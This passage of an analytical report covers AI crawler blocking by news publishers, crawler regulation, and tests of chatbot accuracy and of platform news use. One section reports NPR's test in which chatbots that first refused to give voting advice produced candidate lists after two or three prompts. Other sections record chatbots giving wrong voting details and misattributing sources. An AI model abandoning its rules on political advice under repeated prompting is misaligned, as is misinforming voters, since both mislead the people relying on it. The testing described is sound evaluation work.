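The main drawback of blocking AI crawlers is reduced visibility. At a Digiday conference, one publishing executive said that the company's search team had noticed more visits from chatbots and asked colleagues not to block them. A consultant quoted in Digiday's *How 3 publishers are making their sites more/less habitable to AI crawlers* warned that restricting access to content could make the technology site 404 Media harder to find in AI search results.

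Most publishers would still lose little traffic by blocking AI crawlers. Chatbots supply well under 1% of visits, so losing all of them would matter much less than the decline in visits from Google search. The loss could grow quickly if people used chatbots more for news, and a publisher that had blocked the crawlers might then find it hard to catch up. But a publisher can unblock them at any time, which makes blocking now less risky.

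Blocking may also change which sources AI systems learn from. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of sites known for misinformation. More than half of the reputable sites refused GPTBot, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites did.

The effect on the mix can be estimated from the sites in the study that had a valid robots.txt file. There were 3,179 reputable sites and 493 misinformation sites, so misinformation sites made up 13% of the total. If half of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites refuse GPTBot, the sites open to it are:

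Reputable: 3,179 × 0.50 ≈ 1,590

Misinformation: 493 × 0.95 ≈ 468

Misinformation sites then make up about 23% of those open to GPTBot. This is a substantial increase, but it applies only to the sites the researchers chose to study. AI companies can also get reliable news through licensing deals and filter out unreliable pages before training. The calculation measures how blocking changes the supply of news to AI companies, but not how much it changes chatbots' answers.

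### Whether blocking reduces visits

Zhao and Berman provide the main evidence on what happens to a news site's traffic when it blocks AI crawlers. They studied 30 large newspaper sites and used archived robots.txt files to find the week each first refused an AI crawler. Most first did so in mid-to-late 2023. The main analysis stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, so that the resulting loss of search visits would not distort the comparison.

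Zhao and Berman used a method called difference-in-differences. For each site that blocked AI crawlers, they measured how visits changed afterwards, then subtracted the change over the same weeks at sites that blocked them later or not at all. For example, if visits fell by 10% at the sites that blocked and 3% at the others, the estimated effect would be a loss of about 7%. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without blocking.

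Three sources of traffic data gave similar results for the first six weeks:

| Traffic data | Estimated effect on weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7% | −13% to −1% |
| Semrush | −7% | −13% to +1% |
| Comscore | −6% | −14% to +2% |

The Comscore data record browsing by American households, so lost crawler visits cannot explain that result. But only the SimilarWeb estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. With a longer follow-up, the estimates stayed negative but were no longer distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks.

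The effect also seems to depend on a site's size. Using Semrush data for 500 news sites, Zhao and Berman estimated a traffic loss of about 7% for the 50 largest and 3% for the next 50, and a gain of about 2% for the other 400. The last two estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and traffic data are less accurate for small sites.

Several checks support the main result. Before they blocked AI crawlers, the sites that did so were not losing visits faster than the others. When the researchers assigned made-up blocking dates at random, two of their three tests produced no loss as large as the real one in 50 attempts. They also found that other changes to robots.txt, such as those related to paywalls, did not explain the result.

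The study's weak point is its explanation. It suggests that chatbots mentioned blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them directly, because chatbots themselves sent publishers very few visits at the time. This is hard to reconcile with a 7% loss in six weeks. Blocking a training crawler does not remove articles from a model already trained on them. In 2024, only 3% of people across six countries used AI for news each week, and they would have had to account for an implausibly large share of newspaper visits to explain the loss.

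Publishers may have made other changes when they blocked AI crawlers, such as tightening a paywall or promoting fewer stories on social media. Zhao and Berman could detect changes in robots.txt but not every business decision. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that large sites lost some visits soon after blocking, but weaker evidence that blocking caused the loss.

The study also gives publishers little evidence about default blocking in 2026, because its sites were refusing particular AI crawlers and chatbots have many more users now. Reuters reported no decline in traffic after switching to default blocking, but it had made the switch less than six weeks earlier. A loss of a few per cent would be hard to notice in that time, because a news site's traffic rises and falls with events. A publisher with many similar local sites could run a better test by choosing at random which ones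 start blocking.

### Licensing and Cloudflare's defaults

Large publishers increasingly combine blocking with licensing. Digiday reports that publishers now more commonly have four or five AI licensing partners instead of one. News Corp has deals with OpenAI and Meta and is suing Perplexity, a strategy its chief executive, Robert Thomson, calls "woo and sue".

Smaller publishers have less to bargain with. Search Engine Journal notes that licensing payments remain small relative to income from search, and that default blocking could remain a tool for big publishers if no one else gets deals. A local newspaper that blocks AI crawlers loses the same kind of visibility as Reuters does, but AI companies may not think its articles are worth negotiating for.

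Publishers might benefit from acting together. The SPUR Coalition, a group of publishers developing technical standards for licensing and protecting content, grew to 36 organisations in June 2026. Shared standards would lower the cost of making deals with small publishers, but would not by themselves give AI companies a reason to make them.

Cloudflare has made technical blocking easier for sites of every size. Digiday's *‘Cloudflare is locking the door’* reported on a setting that lets customers block all AI crawlers with one click. In July 2025 the company began blocking AI crawlers on new customers' websites unless the owner chose to admit them. Time, Sky News and Ziff Davis were among the companies that supported this. Cloudflare has also proposed ways for crawlers to prove who operates them, so that a site can admit a company it has a deal with and refuse impostors.

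Cloudflare's default applies only to AI crawlers, unlike the approved lists at Reuters and Dow Jones, which cover all bots. Cloudflare enforces it on its own network, so a site can use it without adding a rule to robots.txt. As more sites rely on such services, audits of robots.txt files will give a less complete picture of what crawlers can reach.

### Rules on crawling in the UK, EU and United States

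Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support a single robots.txt instruction for refusing AI training, which would replace separate rules for each company's crawlers (CNA, *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, and the companies have set different timetables for it (Abu-Fadel, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, 2026). Fox expects the standard in early 2027. The instruction would not cover search or live answers, the uses most likely to replace a visit to a publisher.

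The UK's competition regulator requires Google to let websites opt out of its AI search features. Publishers told Digiday that they could barely use this right, because Google had been slow to provide the data they needed to judge how opting out would affect them.

British publishers also support the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill, which targets bots that hide their purpose or operator. The bill is unlikely to pass without government backing but could influence other laws, according to Tobitt (2026) in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*.

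The EU gives a refusal in robots.txt more legal weight. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible web pages for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right in machine-readable form. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations. A publisher's robots.txt file can therefore affect whether copying is lawful, though the publisher may still struggle to find out which pages a company used.

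The New York legislature has passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which targets hidden crawlers that harm news sites. It would let a publisher ask for a subpoena to identify a crawler's operator, seek a court order to stop the crawling and recover damages. As of 24 June 2026, the act still needed the governor's signature.

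## Accuracy tests of chatbots and experiments on news use

Only 20% of people in the survey trust news from AI chatbots, but the survey cannot show whether the chatbots are accurate enough to deserve more trust. It also cannot show whether getting news through platforms changes how much people trust the news or know about it. Journalists have tested accuracy by checking chatbots' answers, and researchers have tested the effects of platforms by changing where randomly chosen people get their news.

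### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest accuracy tests. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions were based on what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each question began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

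Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and some problem in 81%. Significant problems most often involved sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy, including altered quotations (20%), and missing context (14%).

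The last column below covers factual accuracy alone, without quotations, and comes from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Free version, May–June 2025 | Model | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | Default, unnamed | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | Default, unnamed | 30% | 15% | 16% |

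Gemini had by far the worst overall score but the fewest serious factual errors. Its main fault was making claims without citing a page that supported them, which leaves readers unable to check answers that may well be right. Gemini produced about 42% of all the answers with a significant problem. On average, about 34% of each of the other three chatbots' answers had a significant problem.

About 17% of answers had a significant factual error, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were wrong. The journalists rated half of the answers as completely accurate. An error rate of one in six is still poor for news, especially as the chatbots declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study.

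Bad sourcing can also harm publishers. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact and attributed them to Radio France. It linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. In separate BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

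The chatbots performed worst on fast-changing stories. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. This matters because about a third of people who get news from chatbots use them for the latest news. The study probably understates the problem, since the broadcasters had to choose their questions well in advance and so included fewer developing stories.

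The test conditions may also have made the chatbots look more accurate than they normally are. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI crawlers but lifted those blocks while they collected the answers. Outside the test, a chatbot might have to rely on worse sources.

On the other hand, the graders worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU wants tighter rules for AI companies. Hiding the chatbots' names stopped graders from favouring one over another, but they could still be strict with all of them. However, the broadcasters' project teams checked the evidence for every significant problem. More importantly, nobody graded news articles or search results in the same way, so the study cannot show whether people would be better informed using those instead.

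### How old the results are

All four chatbots could search the web, but the models tested are now well out of date. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when the study came out in October 2025. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one, which suggests that such updates help.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using the 45% figure at a United Nations event in July 2026, so it has apparently not published a new round.

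The BBC's comparison suggests that chatbots have become more accurate. States United's *AI and Elections*, which examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in the fall of 2025 and the following winter, also found that accuracy was improving, although the answers were often incomplete and pointed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. By contrast, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites an older test in which ChatGPT Search was completely wrong on 57% of 200 queries, and maintains that such numbers "have not improved".

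### Tests of propaganda and voting information in 2026

The newer tests cover narrower subjects than the EBU's and mostly come from the American midterm campaign.

Chatbots did best in a test of false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) for the American public radio network NPR. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions with a false premise, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines.

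Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%). NPR was lenient towards the search engines, counting a search as a failure only if all the relevant links on the first page gave false information. The comparison is still less certain than 300 results would suggest, because every product got the same 30 questions and one difficult question could cause several failures.

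In NPR's test, AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries were mostly right. Microsoft's Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries were wrong. Google said that the questions were rare and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures still gave useful context. Microsoft said its AI answers draw on search results and encouraged people to check the sources.

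Voting information was harder for chatbots. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported a study that the consultancy Dewey Square Group conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The study covered Claude, Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%.

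Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through its API, the interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through the API and the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

NPR also ran its own test of whether five chatbots would tell New Yorkers whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to some of the invented voters after two or three prompts. OpenAI objected that NPR had tried to provoke a particular response and that most people don't use ChatGPT that way. Anthropic said Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week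 in September. Meta replied with a general statement about its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond. The test measured whether chatbots keep to their rules on political advice rather than whether their facts are right.

In a larger test, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. The chatbots left out the address's congressional district in 48% of the guides and got it wrong in 22% of the rest, so about 41% of all the guides named the right district. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI Mode made the fewest errors, mainly because they usually left the district out.

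Amazon, whose Alexa+ was among the least accurate, said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's voter guides. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. Google said its systems check AI Mode's claims against trusted data.

| What the chatbots had to do | Published | Failure rate | Models and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
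| Answer 30 common news questions | October 2025 | 17% had a significant factual error | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two unnamed defaults; search available |
| Challenge 30 false foreign stories | August 2026 | 7% did not | Abu-Fadel names no versions or search settings |
| Name a voter's congressional district | October 2026 | 22% of the districts named were wrong | No versions named; some answers cited websites |
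| Explain how to vote | November 2026 | 14% wrong or outdated | Bot Mutiny names no versions or search settings |

These rates cannot be read as a trend, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in what counts as a failure. The missing details about versions and search are also a weakness. A chatbot that answers from memory is likely to give last year's deadline, while one that searches the web can find the current deadline or repeat someone else's mistake. A company may also run several models under one name, so "Claude" or "ChatGPT" could refer to products of different quality. Answers can also vary by user. MIT researchers studying this told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about chatbots' accuracy (Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

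### Where the errors come from

Searching the web makes chatbots more current, but their answers then depend on what they find. Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors in voter guides to websites that appeared to be written largely by AI. ChatGPT put a Georgia county in the wrong district because a small site run by one man had made the same mistake.

Political groups can also supply the sources that chatbots cite. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. About 48% cited at least one partisan website made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells source ratings, so it benefits from drawing attention to this problem. The answers could still have been accurate, since the finding concerns only their sources.

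Chatbots are better at rejecting false stories that journalists have already checked. In research by Morgan Wack and colleagues, which Abu-Fadel also describes, AI models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. This helps explain why the chatbots did well on foreign propaganda, which fact-checkers follow closely, and badly on the details of county elections. It also means chatbots could get worse if reputable news sites blocked them, though licensing deals would reduce the effect.

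### Whether the low trust is deserved

On this evidence, people are right to be wary of chatbots, but there is little reason to distrust them more than other online sources. In the only test that compared them directly, chatbots did better than search engines. 32% of people trust news from search engines. But the test covered only one kind of question, and a search page lets people see several sources at once.

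Trust also looks higher when the question is about something more specific than "news". The BBC found in 2025 that just over a third of British adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, while the *Digital News Report* found that only 6% of its British respondents trusted news from chatbots. The BBC's figures support the EBU's concern about people who trust chatbots too much, because a third is too many when the question is about an election deadline or a death toll that is still rising.

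### What random assignment adds

Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) repeats what the *Digital News Report* calls "an apparent paradox". More people get their news through platforms, yet they trust the news they find there less and worry more about misinformation. Platforms may erode trust, but people who already distrust journalists may also prefer platforms.

Random assignment separates these explanations. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 3,000 people to decide who will follow news accounts on Instagram. The two groups will contain similar shares of young people, keen news readers and people who dislike journalists. They will also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure, which statistical adjustments to a survey cannot achieve. If one group trusts the news more two weeks later, by more than chance would produce, being assigned to follow the accounts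 must have caused the difference.

### Following news accounts

In 2025, Sacha Altay, Emma Hoes and Magdalena Wojcieszak published an experiment with 3,395 people in France and Germany. They gave participants an incentive to follow accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. One group followed news organisations, and the other followed accounts unrelated to news. By the end, those who followed news organisations knew more about current affairs, were better at telling true stories from false ones, and trusted the news more.

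This is evidence against the idea that seeing news on a platform is enough by itself to lower trust. It fits the Reuters Institute's finding that trust in most individual news brands is holding up, because the participants saw news from established brands.

However, both groups stayed on the same platforms, so the experiment compared a feed with more news to a feed with less. The Institute's argument is about people who move from television and news websites to platforms, which no one in the experiment did. An ordinary feed also contains far less professional news than the one the researchers arranged. *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that news and politics make up only a small part of what people see on social media.

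That paper describes a field experiment on 28,457 American Twitter users who mostly posted about sport, entertainment and lifestyle. The researchers tried to get them to follow news accounts, then recorded which accounts they followed and what they liked and shared. This design can test whether people will add news to their feeds without being paid, which the French and German trial could not. But the experiment did not measure what users learned or whom they trusted.

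### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Other researchers have paid people to leave a platform. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 Facebook users. They randomly chose who would deactivate their accounts for four weeks from among those willing to do so for about $100.

Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of the news by 0.19 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move the average person from the 50th to about the 42nd percentile of the group that stayed. Leaving also reduced political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations. People who left spent about 15% less time on news, so they did not make up for the loss with other sources.

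A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and a team that included researchers at Meta paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, in samples of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. This time, leaving Facebook had no significant effect on the main measure of knowledge. Further analysis suggested that people knew less about general news but perhaps also believed less misinformation. The effects on polarisation were close to zero.

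Together, these experiments support the survey's finding that many people get news from Facebook, including people who come across it by accident. They also suggest that news on platforms partly adds to people's other news use instead of replacing it. This conflicts with the fear that platforms mostly draw people away from publishers, although the evidence comes from Americans who still had their older news habits in 2018. The main results were about knowledge and politics, so they provide little evidence about trust in news.

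### Learning from chatbots

Chatbots' mistakes do not necessarily leave people misinformed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in a series of randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, and summarised them in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of the four subjects, and rated the claims again.

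People came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, especially on the subjects they had researched. The improvement was almost identical for chatbots and search engines. It held even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

This is compatible with the high error rates in the EBU's test. An answer with one mistake can still correct several misconceptions, and people who use a search engine also come across mistakes. But the British trials covered long-running issues that appear extensively in AI models' training data, so the result may not apply to the latest news, where the EBU found that chatbots performed worst. The sessions were also short, so the trials could not test what people remember after months of relying on a chatbot.

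A chatbot limited to selected sources might avoid some of the errors in the voter guides. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes one that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign, people who used the chatbot rated it accurate and trustworthy. They also reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party.

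Those ratings reflect users' opinions of the answers, and users might also have rated a confident wrong answer highly. The experiment shows that people can quickly come to trust a particular chatbot. It is weaker evidence on whether using chatbots raises trust in AI news generally, which would help explain why 44% of users trust AI news but only 17% of non-users do. AISI's summary does not answer that question either, because it reports effects on knowledge, not trust.

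### Why short trials cannot explain a worldwide fall in trust

Trust in news fell by 3 percentage points across 48 markets between 2025 and 2026, but the experiments on social media lasted only two to six weeks and took place in France, Germany and the United States, where platforms, broadcasters and politics differ from those in the Philippines or Peru. Participants agreed to change their habits for a reward, so they may not be typical even of their own countries. The Facebook experiments tested the platform as it was in 2018 and 2020, before Meta cut back on news and later brought more of it back.

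Too few people started getting news on platforms that year to explain much of such a sudden fall, even if the effect on them was large. Platforms could have had a larger effect by changing what their existing users see, but an experiment from an earlier year cannot detect that.

Experiments on individuals also miss effects that spread through a whole society. If platforms make politicians' attacks on journalists more common, people who never use social media will hear about them on television or from friends. People who leave Facebook would then lose as much trust as those who stay, and an experiment comparing the two groups would find no difference. The pattern that Fletcher and colleagues found across 46 countries fits such an effect, but without random assignment it is hard to know whether platforms caused it.
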